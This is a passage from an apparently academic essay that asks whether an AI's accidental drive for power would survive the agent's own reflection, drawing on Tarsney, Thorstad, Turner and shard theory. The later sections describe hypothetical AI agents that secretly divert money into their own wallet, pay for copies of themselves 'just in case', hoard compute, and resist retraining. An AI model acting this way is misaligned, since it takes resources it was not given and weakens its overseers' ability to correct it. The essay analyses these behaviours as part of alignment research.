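Because certain things are useful, Bostrom infers that many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow objects to this inference in an early draft of *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow won't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would only delay the milk.

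Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve your ends without any drawbacks, then of course power is useful, but so are birthday candles if they have no drawbacks. If "power" means having more options, it is not always useful. A long menu, for example, takes longer to read, and some people would rather choose from a short one.

Gallow then asks what a rational agent would choose if someone picked its desires at random. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it more resources. A bias appears when choices come in sequence. Suppose the agent can take a prize each day or wait for the next day's prize, and the game ends when it takes one. If it settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it will very probably wait on the first day, because with a hundred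 prizes, for example, all but one of the possible plans begin by waiting.

The agent is keeping its options open, which looks like power-seeking, but it waits because it probably prefers one of the later prizes. When that prize comes, it will take it and give up the rest. If it also liked having options for their own sake, it might let its favourite prize go by. This liking would usually agree with its other desires, but would conflict with them when it should stop waiting.

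Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar distinction and adds that how far an agent pursues something also matters. Thorstad wants to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He is criticizing the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which requires far more than a tendency to find power useful. Premises 1 and 2 don't require anything that strong, but the bank example is a problem for them too, because an agent can find money useful for most of its goals and still object to some ways of getting it.

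Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting reassigned rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. People don't acquire their values by shuffling numbers, and he argues that an intelligent system with reasonable training wouldn't either.

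In another of his examples, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then prevent agents from doing harm just by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and would treat Dreamland like shutdown. If so, the number of states an agent can reach poorly predicts what it will do, and the theorem's argument about shutdown is also much weaker.

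An agent reflecting on its drive for power can consult the values it has, so it doesn't need to know what most reassignments of those values would favour, as someone predicting its behaviour from outside might. For the milk agent, C(A) could be large even if every other agent found power useful.

### Options that power cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We know nothing about which outcomes it values. By the simplest of his four definitions of power, one situation gives the agent more power than another if the agent can do everything there that it could do in the other, and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to choose the situation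 with more power.

Money or compute might do even more for an agent by improving its chances of getting whatever it wants. Tarsney shows that an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose a situation that extends its options in every direction like this, and will accept some risk to reach it. He adds that applying this result to real resources takes a good deal of idealisation.

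Most real choices open some options and close others, so neither result applies to them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. The veto guarantees it an outcome worth 1, while the boost gives it an expected utility of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. So whether the veto or the boost is more useful depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that any ranking by power that covers every pair of situations will sometimes fail to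 predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

A reflecting agent knows its goals, so it can rank the veto and the boost by how well they serve R. But its drive for power may not follow that ranking. Training gives an agent a liking for a particular thing, such as spare processors, which may be a kind of power that does little for its other values. If the agent that is easy to please had acquired a strong liking for boosts, it would choose the boost, and its remaining values would get a sixth less than they could have.

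Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive, whatever it wanted, unless it already expected to do very well or had to give up a great deal to get it. Agents' behavior is much harder to predict in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing power rules out things like a quiet private life.

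### What is left of premises 1 and 2

A modest form of Premise 1 still holds. Extra options cannot make an agent worse off if it gives up nothing to get them and chooses well among them, because it can ignore the ones it doesn't need. General-purpose resources will usually make it better off. But this is about having power, and it doesn't follow that getting more power is usually worth what the agent has to give up.

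Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, even in its original form. A drive for power affects how well the agent does by R only when it changes what the agent does. If gathering resources is already the best action under R, the agent loses nothing by having the drive. If something else is best, such as fetching the milk, the agent may lose a lot, however useful power is in general. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about how much an agent loses in situations where it would serve its remaining values better by no longer gathering power. We can learn little about that loss from the theorems, but an invented numerical example can help.

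### The doubling example

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of a resource, such as money. Whatever it doesn't spend doubles in each of three periods, and at the end it decides how to use the total. Each unit it spends at the end on its remaining values, R, adds the same amount of value. Without an accidental value, the agent spends nothing until the end and then has 800 units for R.

If the agent also has a drive for power, it likes holding units for their own sake. It too lets everything double three times. At the end it keeps 20% of the total, or 160 units, and spends the other 640 on R.

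Suppose the agent has a taste for polished stones instead. It spends 20% of what it has on them before each doubling and again at the end.

| | No accidental value | Drive for power | Taste for stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After the first doubling | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| After the second doubling | 400 | 400 | 256 |
| After the third doubling | 800 | 800 | about 410 |
| Spent on R at the end | 800 | 640 | about 328 |

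C(A) is 160 for the drive for power and about 472 for the taste for stones. The agent spends only about 185 units on stones, so most of R's loss is growth that never happened. The 20 units it spends before the first doubling would have become 160 by the end, which is as much as R loses in total to the drive for power. The gap widens with more periods. After ten doublings, R still gets 80% of the maximum if the agent has the drive for power, but less than 9% if it has the taste for stones.

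An agent loses nothing by R's standard if it follows the drive for power during the first three periods, because every agent with a use for the resource has the same reason to let it grow. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved something similar in a model that Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the model, an agent moves resources between regions of a universe. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns at least the resources it uses in a region, and sometimes more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in that region and could use the extra resources elsewhere, every optimal plan draws new resources from the region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. Thorstad finds these results unsurprising, and they don't show that an agent would want resources for their own sake. But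 letting units double is a cheap lunch that harms nothing in R, so the same choice is best for both R and a drive for power until the end.

The difference between 160 and 472 affects what the agent keeps only if its values are hard enough to change, but not too hard. Suppose that removing either the drive for power or the taste for stones would make R lose the equivalent of 300 units at the end. By the remaining-values standard, the agent would drop the taste for stones and tolerate the drive for power, consistent with the argument. If the loss were only 100 units, it would drop both, and if it were 500, it would keep both. The drive for power has an advantage only when the loss from removal is between 160 and 472 units.

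### Patient values and harmless quirks

The comparison also assumes that the stone-lover is impatient, which it need not be. An agent that cares only how many stones it ends up with, not when it gets them, should let its units double before it buys any. It could then buy the same 185 units' worth of stones at the end and have about 615 left for R, instead of 328. Both R and the taste for stones would be satisfied at least as well as before, so even by the all-values standard the agent should change its plan, and it can do this without changing its values.

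If the agent buys stones early because it wants them early, then its values are the problem. But reflection could change the taste for stones without removing it. The agent could stop caring about when it gets its stones, wait until the end, and spend 20% on them then. That would leave 640 for R, the same amount that the drive for power leaves, so the drive would no longer have an advantage.

Judged by R alone, removing the taste would be better than reforming it, because all 800 units would then go to R. The agent would choose reform only if removal used up at least 160 more units than reform, or if the agent gave the stones some weight when deciding. Either could be true. People who want to spend less on a hobby often find it easier to set a budget than to stop enjoying it.

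Some accidental values can't be satisfied later, though. If a user is wrong today, an agent with a sycophantic inclination has to choose today between agreeing with her and correcting her. It can't postpone agreeing until accuracy no longer matters. A drive for power may therefore still interfere less with the agent's other values than sycophancy does, even if it has no advantage over a taste for stones that the agent can satisfy later.

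Some accidental values take less from the agent's other values than a drive for power does. Suppose the agent likes its file names to have an even number of letters. Choosing such names takes almost no effort, so R receives practically all of the 800 units. After ten doublings the agent has 102,400 units. A drive for power that withholds 20% would keep 20,480 of them, while the preference about file names would still take almost nothing. If reflection removes values mainly because of what they take from the others, this preference should be more likely to survive than the drive for power.

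The claim should therefore be narrower. A drive for power may interfere less with the agent's other values than do values that use up resources early or that conflict with R at times the agent can't choose. It has no such advantage over accidental values in general.

### Spending without a deadline

So far, the agent has had to decide at the end of the third period. Suppose instead that growth stops then, but the agent can hold its 800 units for as long as it likes. By R alone, it should spend them all immediately, since it gains nothing by waiting.

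An agent with a drive for power has another reason to wait. Suppose it values spending one unit on R now at 1, and holding that unit for a month at w. It values each month at a fraction γ of the month before, so by waiting a month to spend the unit, it gains w and loses 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, it will wait whenever w is more than 0.01. It faces the same choice every month and waits each time, so R never receives anything, and C(A) rises from 160 units to all 800.

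This drive would seem weak in any single month, because the agent would give up little more than a hundredth of a unit to hold a unit for that long. But a patient agent cares almost as much about holding it next month, and the month after that, so the drive outweighs everything R could gain from the unit. In the earlier case, a deadline limited the loss to 20%.

The loss would also be smaller if the agent's desire for more power faded as it gained power. If it wanted a reserve of 160 units and didn't care about holding more, it would spend the other 640 at once, with or without a deadline. The danger to R comes when no amount of power satisfies the drive and the agent is patient enough to keep putting off using its power.

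An agent can delay endlessly even without a drive for power. If the units kept doubling forever, an agent that cared only about R would do better by waiting one more period, at least if it didn't discount the future too steeply. The same would be true in every later period, and if the agent always waited, R would receive nothing. No policy would be best for R, so C(A) would have no definite value. With most real resources, waiting eventually stops helping, because growth slows, owners set deadlines, and an agent that waits too long may lose what it has.

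The compute agent's drive conflicts little with R while the agent is gathering processors, and the conflict appears when it has to use them. During a long project, it might reserve capacity for weeks without acting against its other values. Near the deadline, when the project needs every processor, it might hold some back. If most of its jobs are short, it reaches that point many times a day. An ideal agent will include the processors it would hold back in C(A) even if it reflects at the start of the project, before its liking for spare capacity has interfered with its other values.

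## Whether the drive is redundant, and what limited computation changes

If an accident erased the compute agent's liking for spare processors, the agent would still reserve extra capacity for jobs that often crash. The change would not harm its remaining values, R, and would serve them slightly better because the agent would no longer waste anything on folders.

If power is useful for nearly every goal, a drive to seek it for its own sake seems redundant, because an agent will seek power anyway to achieve its other goals. Convergence can then explain why an agent would tolerate the drive, since the drive mostly leads to actions the agent would take anyway. But for the same reason, the agent would have no need to restore the drive after losing it. Making power even more useful wouldn't give the agent more reason to restore the drive, because the agent would then seek power more often without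 it too.

This objection is correct for an ideal agent because, as shown earlier, C(A), the cost of keeping a value, is never negative for such an agent. The drive can only be useful to agents that fall short of the ideal.

### Can anyone tell the two motives apart?

For a similar reason, gwern doubted that a terminal drive for power adds any danger beyond that of ordinary instrumental power-seeking. Turner made his two predictions, about steering and unplanned power-seeking, for systems built up to 2027, and he accepted that if they failed, it would be some evidence against his view. In a comment on the version Turner posted as TurnTrout, gwern replied that both predictions already seemed true, for reasons unrelated to a terminal drive. Language models are easy to steer in general, and they often follow useful rules of thumb that nobody can explain as part of a plan.

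This answer works better against the prediction about unplanned power-seeking than against the one about steering. Turner predicted that power would be an *easier* target than other goals, and showing that models are easy to steer in general doesn't establish this. But even if power did turn out to be the easiest target, that might be because power is useful for so many tasks.

gwern compares spare compute to insurance, or to adding checks to new code. Usually it makes no difference, but sometimes it saves the day, and an agent that gave up whenever its hardware failed would be useless for almost any purpose. Suppose a reserve takes one minute of useful work to arrange, and a crash without a reserve wastes twenty. The agent should then make the reserve whenever the chance of a crash is above one in twenty. If the chance is one in ten, nine reserves out of ten will go unused, and the agent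 will have been right to make all of them. Someone who looked through its logs and found idle processors would learn very little about its motives.

gwern also argues that every agent at some point stops deliberating and just acts. One could say that muscles "intrinsically desire" to contract when told to, but people still move their arms for a purpose. Similarly, circuits in a neural network might push towards power without any calculation, while the agent they belong to wants power only as a means. Turner's relayed reply was that the desire belongs to the whole agent, and that the circuits don't carry out a broader plan that happens to call for power. This makes his claim clearer, but gives no new reason to believe it.

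The two motives do lead to different behaviour when more power has no further use, such as when the chance of a crash is zero or at the end of the doubling example. Only an agent with the drive would still hold something back in those cases.

But it is hard to be sure that power has no further use. In Turner's invented story, an agent that earns money online for its user puts a little of the money into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner considers this the only decision in the milder version of the story that is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. But the agent might want the money for some other, unknown goal. The more goals power is useful for, the harder it is to find a situation in which it is useful for none of them. The agent also negotiates so aggressively that it loses business partners it will need later. That doesn't show a terminal drive either, because a far-sighted agent that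 valued power for its own sake would have kept its partners.

Developers can't separate the two motives by rewarding actions, so Turner hopes they can base feedback on the model's internal activity instead. An agent reflecting on its own values may face the same difficulty. If it knows itself mainly through its logs, it may interpret years of holding unused reserves as prudence and never realise there is a value to examine.

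### Internal rewards for limited agents

The redundancy objection assumes that an agent effortlessly notices whenever power would be useful. This is false of a bounded agent, which has limited computation, foresight or self-knowledge. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines the optimal program for such an agent as the one that performs best among those its machine can run, which may not include a program that plans perfectly. A program with a built-in preference for something useful may then outperform one that has only the correct goal and too little time to work out how to achieve it.

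In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) showed in simulations how large this effect can be. Designers of reinforcement learning systems normally reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Singh and colleagues instead measured success separately, by what they called fitness, such as the amount of food eaten over a lifetime. They then searched for the reward that led a limited agent to the greatest fitness.

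In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, divided by walls into three corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird builds a statistical model of its world and can plan any number of steps ahead, but the model's predictions depend only on the bird's current observation, so they don't account for which corridors it has already checked.

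When Singh and colleagues rewarded the bird only for eating, it ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps. After finding food in a place, it kept expecting food there, although the next worm was always somewhere else. A bird that moved at random ate 60.51 worms, and a bird given the best reward that the search found ate 408.70. These are averages over 200 simulated worlds.

The best reward gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done recently. The experimenters measured the latter as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bird therefore went from corridor to corridor for variety and found worms on the way. It ate far more worms than it would have if it had been rewarded only for eating.

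The liking for variety only partly compensated for a missing memory. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same experiment for 200,000 steps and added a bird that kept track of where it had looked. Rewarded only for eating, this bird ate 0.1153 worms per step. The bird with the flawed model and the best internal reward ate 0.0745, about two thirds as many.

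Another experiment by Singh and colleagues is closer to the case of power, because the agent is rewarded for using a means well before the means has any use. The agent lives on a larger grid with two boxes it can open. In one condition, the boxes contain no food for the first half of its life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested favoured opening boxes when the agent was hungry, even though this didn't feed it during that half. The agent spent its early life running between the boxes, and when food appeared it already knew what to do. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it then spent too little time eating, so rewarding the means helped only when the reward was the right strength.

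None of these experiments involved a liking for power. They show that an agent can achieve more of one thing by also wanting another, if the extra desire makes up for one of the agent's limitations. The experimenters also tried many rewards and picked the best, whereas a drive that arises by accident may not have the right strength. Training gives some protection against a drive that is too strong, but only if the tasks require the agent to use its resources, so that an agent that just gathers them scores badly.

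A useful drive may also be hard to make harmless. Designers can add shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. These may be enough for an agent that will eventually find the best policy. But the bird with the flawed model can't find the worms by planning, so it needs a reward that lastingly changes what it tries to do. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping rewards can't do this. A reward that does may also lead a more capable agent astray. If the bird could see the worm, for example, a strong liking for variety might sometimes draw it away from its food.

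### A short-sighted agent in the doubling example

The doubling example can show how this might work for power. As before, the agent starts with 100 units, which double in each of three periods if it holds them. It can also spend units on R at any time, and each unit spent adds 1 to R. The agent now considers only the immediate result of its next action, not what it could do after that.

If this agent has no drive for power, it compares spending its 100 units now, which adds 100 to R, with holding them, which adds nothing yet. It can see that holding them would give it 200 units after the first doubling, but unspent units add nothing to R, and the agent doesn't look far enough ahead to see itself spending them. So it spends everything immediately, adding 100 to R.

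Now suppose the agent has a drive for power that makes it value each unit it holds at three quarters of a unit spent on R. Before each doubling, holding a unit is worth 1.5 to it, because the unit will become two, while spending the unit is worth only 1, so it waits. At the end nothing will double any more, so holding a unit is worth 0.75 and spending it is worth 1. Suppose the agent nevertheless keeps a fifth of its total, as in the original example, and spends the other 640 on R. The cost of keeping the drive is then 100 − 640, or −540.

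R now gives the agent a positive reason to keep the drive. If an accident removed the drive, restoring it would serve R better than leaving it out. The drive also serves R better than a harmless accidental value does. A preference for file names with an even number of letters takes almost nothing from R, but it doesn't stop the agent from spending its 100 units in the first period. The benefit is much larger with ten doublings, since R would receive 81,920 units with the drive and still only 100 without it.

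This depends on the strength of the drive, however. If the agent valued a held unit at less than half a spent one, it wouldn't wait even if waiting would give it two. If it valued a held unit at more than a spent one, it would never spend anything, and R would lose the 100 units it could have had. Between those limits, the agent would save its units and still spend them later.

Whether the drive helps also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that looks two steps ahead can see that if it holds the units for one period, it can then spend 200, so it waits even without a drive. It does the same in the next two periods, although it never sees more than one doubling at a time, and R eventually receives all 800 units. The extra step of foresight changes the drive's effect from a gain of 540 units to a loss of 160.

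A very far-sighted agent could lose even more. Suppose growth stops after the third doubling but spending has no deadline. The short-sighted agent values holding a unit at 0.75 and spending it at 1, so it spends the 640 units. As in the earlier case without a deadline, a patient agent will postpone spending forever if it values holding a unit for a month at more than 0.01. A drive strong enough to help the short-sighted agent sets that value far higher.

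| How far the agent looks ahead | R without the drive | R with the drive | C(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 100 | 640 | −540 |
| Two steps, with a deadline | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| Far ahead and patient, no deadline | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The drive is the same in all three rows. It helps an agent that can't plan, but it ruins R for an agent that plans well and has no deadline.

### Would the agent adopt a rule instead?

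To discover that C(A) is −540, the short-sighted agent has to predict that its units will grow to 800 if it holds them, a prediction it fails to make when it acts. Perhaps it can make it when it reflects, since it reflects rarely and can use more computation each time. But an agent that understands the situation this well can find something better than the drive, such as a rule to hold everything until the end date and then spend all of it on R. With this rule, R receives 800 units instead of 640.

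If the agent can look no further ahead when it reflects than when it acts, it makes the opposite mistake. It sees that R would receive 100 units in the next step without the drive and nothing with it, so it concludes that the drive is harmful, removes it, and spends the 100 units. An agent that reflects too poorly to think of the rule may therefore also fail to see how the drive helps it.

In an intermediate case, an agent might learn from experience that the drive helps without understanding how. Perhaps the company runs several copies of it, and the copies that like spare processors finish more projects. The agent could then judge that R does better with the liking, even though it couldn't write down when to reserve processors and when to release them. I expect an agent is most likely to actively keep the drive in cases like this.

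A rule also helps only if the agent follows it. When the short-sighted agent chooses between spending and waiting, it still sees 100 units for R if it spends and nothing if it waits. A resolution may not be enough, so the agent might have to lock the units away until the end date. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) compares similar remedies for agents with a related weakness, who exaggerate the effort of the next task as they work through a network of tasks towards a goal. A designer can offer them rewards along the way, or block some routes and put the whole reward at the goal.

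Blocking routes never requires a larger total reward than spreading the reward along the way. If an agent would take a route for the rewards along it, the designer can block all the other routes and move those rewards to the end, and the agent will still take that route. In one network, where the agent exaggerates effort by a factor of 4 and the total reward is 52, blocking a route gets the agent to the goal, but no way of spreading the reward does. By analogy, locking the units away should work at least as well as enjoying having them. The analogy is loose, because these agents can see what lies ahead and the short-sighted agent can't.

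Rules do better in the doubling example than they might elsewhere, since it has only one resource and a known end date. A liking can be useful in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Sorg and colleagues put a simulated bird in a world with a dark room, where it couldn't tell one square from another. The best reward they found discouraged the bird from entering places that its model predicted badly, so it avoided the room by walking around it. They then used the same reward in a world where a large fan blew the bird off course, a problem that a rule against entering dark rooms wouldn't have helped with. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0806 under a reward tuned to that world and 0.0335 under a reward only for eating.

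But an agent can have a general attitude to something without valuing it for its own sake. It could treat each spare processor as worth a certain amount because spare processors have usually been useful, and revise that estimate as it learns more. Guiding its choices this way would take as little computation as a drive does. Reinforcement learning systems already make estimates of this kind when they learn to predict how much reward will follow from a situation.

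Such an estimate can fade too early. Singh and colleagues note that animals lose interest in a signal that used to predict food if food stops following it. In the world with the empty boxes, an agent that opened boxes only because it expected food might have given up long before the food arrived, while one that liked opening them for its own sake would have continued. An agent that needs reserves only once in several years might therefore be better off with a drive for power than with an estimate that it keeps revising downwards. But if it understands this about itself, it can decide to stop revising the estimate until the emergency comes.

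The rule and the estimate are serious alternatives to the drive, but the agent has to install them, and the drive is already there. Replacing the drive with the rule gains R 160 units. If the replacement would use up more than that, the agent should tolerate the drive and leave it alone. If the drive disappeared and the agent had to install something, it would choose the rule, unless restoring the drive would use up over 160 fewer units than installing the rule.

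### Whether the drive outlives its usefulness

More capable agents should have less use for the drive. Sorg and colleagues tested this in a version of the corridor world where the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. They varied the limit from 0 to 9 and searched for the best reward at each setting. At 0, the bird moved at random, whatever its reward. From 8 steps on, it could plan a route to the worm from any square, and no other reward did better than rewarding only eating. At limits in between, a liking for variety helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

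They conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains from having goals other than the ones its designer cares about, and that the benefit of having other goals shrinks as the agents available to the designer become less limited. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of curiosity, which an AI might drop once it could calculate the value of information directly. An AI that could calculate the value of spare processors might drop its liking for them too.

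Eight steps are enough only because the grid is so small. No agent can foresee everything relevant to a company's next ten years, and a more capable agent will probably take on harder projects. It may therefore remain limited in ways that some built-in liking could make up for. But that liking need not be for power, because as the agent learns to manage resources well, its limitations may lie elsewhere, such as in predicting what other people will do.

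An agent that examines its values only once could keep a drive for too long. If it can look only one step ahead when it reflects, and its records show that the drive helps, it will rightly keep the drive. After an upgrade lets it look two steps ahead, the same drive is bad for R. The agent has to examine the drive again to discover this, and it can't work out from its earlier verdict when to do so.

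### What poor reflection does to the comparison

A limited agent may also make mistakes when it changes itself. Everitt and colleagues had shown that an agent that always chooses optimally will keep choosing well by its original goals, even if it can rewrite itself freely. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to study agents that fall slightly short of optimal. Their main case is an agent whose choices at the start may lose up to a small amount, ε, of the value it could have expected.

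Such an agent can deteriorate badly. At each step it values the next step at a fraction γ of the present one, so a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times as much at the start. An initial error of at most ε therefore allows an expected loss at step t of up to

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The second term is the most value that an agent can ever lose, since each step is worth at most 1. If γ is 0.99, that maximum is 100, and the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps. If ε is 0.1, a thousandth of the maximum, the agent may be losing everything after nearly 700 steps. Although this matters a great deal to anyone who is still there, it hardly matters from the agent's original point of view, because the agent barely cares about what happens so far ahead.

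Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too much impatience. These agents lose something from the start, but they never make a change that looks worse to them, so self-modification doesn't add to their loss as it does for agents that make errors in choosing.

The formula describes the worst case for an agent that can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. The result limits how much value an agent might lose but leaves open how its behaviour would change. The agent might start hoarding resources, start squandering them, or stop caring about accuracy. The theorem is therefore not evidence that poor reflection favours power over other values.

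Random errors would weaken the drive's advantage. In the original doubling example, C(A) was 160 for the drive for power and about 472 for the taste for stones. Suppose again that removing either would make R lose 300 units, so that an agent without errors would keep the drive and drop the taste for stones. Now let the agent's estimate of C(A) be off by a random amount, normally distributed around zero. With a standard deviation of 100 units, the agent drops the drive about 8% of the time and the taste for stones about 96% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it drops them about 44% and 57% of the time, so it treats the two almost alike.

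An agent that knows it makes such errors might be more reluctant to change itself, a possibility Tětek and colleagues leave for future work. But this caution would protect sycophancy and the taste for stones as much as the drive for power. If the agent required a saving of at least 500 units before it risked any change, it would keep both the drive for power and the taste for stones.

Poor reflection would favour the drive only if the errors were biased towards it, and they might be. A sycophantic agent that agrees with a mistaken user leaves the wrong answer in the transcript, but when an agent holds too much in reserve, the loss consists of things it could have done and didn't, which are easier to miss. Holding reserves is also easy to justify. In the more dangerous version of Turner's invented story, an AI pays for a copy of itself to run on another cluster "just in case", and explains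 that this will help it serve its user. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people, and suggests that the AI might sincerely believe the explanation. Such an agent would underestimate C(A) for its drive for power without making the same mistake about its taste for stones.

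## How a drive for power protects itself

Premise 4 of the argument is that a drive for power helps to protect itself, which it could do in four ways. An agent with the drive may resist retraining because retraining gives someone else control over it. The resources it has gathered may make it harder to retrain. It may find reasons for taking power that seem to serve its other values. And if its values compete to control its behavior, the drive may crowd out the others.

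These effects support the conclusion only if they protect the drive for power better than they protect other accidental values, such as sycophancy or a taste for polished stones. They would also have to work when the agent itself decides to drop the drive, not only when engineers try to remove it.

### Losing control to an engineer

Almost any terminal value gives an agent some reason to resist retraining. Omohundro (2008) predicted in *The basic AI drives* that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification, and discussed a few exceptions. A drive for power adds another reason, because engineers who can rewrite an agent have power over it even if they never do so.

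Suppose a company wants permission to edit its agent at any time, but for now plans only to correct the agent's spelling. An agent that likes stones may not mind, as long as it trusts the company to leave that liking alone. But an agent with a drive for power loses something as soon as it agrees, because what it can achieve then depends on someone else's permission. This reason to resist applies only to power and perhaps a few similar values, such as a liking for independence.

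Whether the drive protects itself also depends on what kind of power the agent likes. The compute agent likes spare processors, which are a resource, and may not care who controls its code. If the engineers promise not to touch its processors, letting them edit its code takes away nothing it wants. An agent that wants power in general has a reason to avoid losing control, but not to avoid change itself. If an upgrade would let it earn ten times as much, it might volunteer, even at some risk that the upgrade would remove the drive.

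### What the resources protect

An agent can make itself harder to retrain if it has its own money, copies on other people's machines, or influence over staff at the company that runs it. Idle processors in that company's data centre help much less, since the company can switch them off.

In the doubling example, the drive makes no difference to the agent's resources while they are growing, so if engineers came to retrain the agent during that time, it would be equally able to resist with or without the drive. The difference appears once the growth ends, when an agent with the drive still holds 160 units and an agent without it has spent everything. The agent that likes stones has a collection of stones, which wouldn't help it resist retraining.

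An agent's resources protect all of its values together. If an agent has both a drive for power and a sycophantic inclination, and pays for a copy of itself on another machine, the copy will have both. Resources may therefore explain why a power-seeking agent would keep its values longer than another agent would, but not why its drive for power would outlast its sycophancy. They are also irrelevant when the agent itself wants to drop the drive, because it doesn't have to overcome its own defences.

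Gathering resources may make outside interference more likely. A company that never checks whether its agent flatters people may still investigate a large bill for processors nobody used.

### "Just in case"

In Turner's story, an AI notices that other people could interrupt the hardware it runs on, so it pays for a copy of itself "just in case." Turner doesn't assume that the AI has a secret long-term plan. It might care deeply about people and still keep taking a little more than it needs, each time for a reason its other values accept.

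Turner has described how people come up with such reasons. In his example, Alice is an atheist who is dating Rick, who is religious. She wants Rick's approval, and converting would win it, but she would reject a plan to change her beliefs just to please him. Instead, she thinks that going to church would be respectful and might be interesting, and that she can always leave. She goes, finds it rewarding, and eventually converts. An agent that would reject a plan to take power might similarly accept a plan to keep a backup for its user.

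One reader asked how part of Alice's mind could trick the rest. If all her motives draw on the same picture of the world, the ones that oppose conversion should also oppose going to church, since it will lead to conversion. Turner replied that some planning may be unconscious, so not every motive has access to every prediction, but he said he was unsure. Another reader suggested an explanation without a hidden plan. Alice has many half-formed ideas and keeps the ones that none of her motives strongly oppose, so she keeps the idea of going to church but rejects converting for Rick's sake.

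Because power is useful for nearly every goal, an agent can nearly always find an excuse for taking more of it, and the excuse will often be true. People and AI systems can make excuses for other drives too. A sycophantic agent, for example, can tell itself that agreeing with a user is polite. But a drive for power is easier to justify than a drive for something with fewer uses, such as buying polished stones.

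An agent could check some of its excuses against its records. Suppose again that a reserve takes one minute to arrange and saves twenty minutes if the job crashes. If the agent made 1,000 reserves and needed ten of them, it spent 1,000 minutes to save 200, so the reserves were not worth making. It can't check an excuse about a rare disaster this way. If it keeps a copy of itself in case a data centre burns down, it learns very little from ten years without a fire about whether the copy is worth having. So an agent that audits itself honestly may give up its excuses about crashes but keep those about rare disasters.

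A second opinion from another AI may not help either. Turner points out that reading about the agent's actions could activate the same drive for power in the second AI and distort its judgement.

Such excuses can protect the drive from the agent's own reflection, which gathered resources cannot do. But they work only if the agent makes a mistake, because an ideal agent would know how much of its reserve was useful and would count the rest as part of C(A), the cost of keeping the drive.

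### Values that compete inside the agent

Shard theory, a research programme that Turner started with Quintin Pope, describes how values might compete. A mind learns a model of the world, mainly by predicting what it will observe, and reinforcement strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to reward. If a baby enjoys drinking juice, it may develop a "juice shard" that becomes active when juice is around. The shard is usually about juice as the baby understands it, not the taste or the reward.

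An active shard makes some plans more likely than others. The juice shard might remind the baby of the bottle in the kitchen, because in the past this led to plans that ended with juice. Shard theorists call this bidding. Most shards do no planning of their own and only influence the planning in ways that worked before. The theory leaves open how much weight each bid has and how the mind combines bids into a decision.

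Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, summarised shard theory in 2022 as a sympathetic outsider. The summary includes the thesis that agentic shards will seize power. An agentic shard pursues a particular goal strategically in every situation, while other shards may be little more than reflexes. For example, a desire to be healthy might lead you to avoid walking past a sweet shop. Your desire for sweets then doesn't become active, so nothing reinforces it, and it gradually loses influence.

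Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard has a score, and the chance that the agent follows a shard is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose the shards for health and sweets both start at 0, so the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement repeatedly adds 0.1 to the health score and nothing to the sweets score, the agent follows the health shard about 88% of the time after 20 additions and over 99% after 50. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the desire for sweets never being reinforced.

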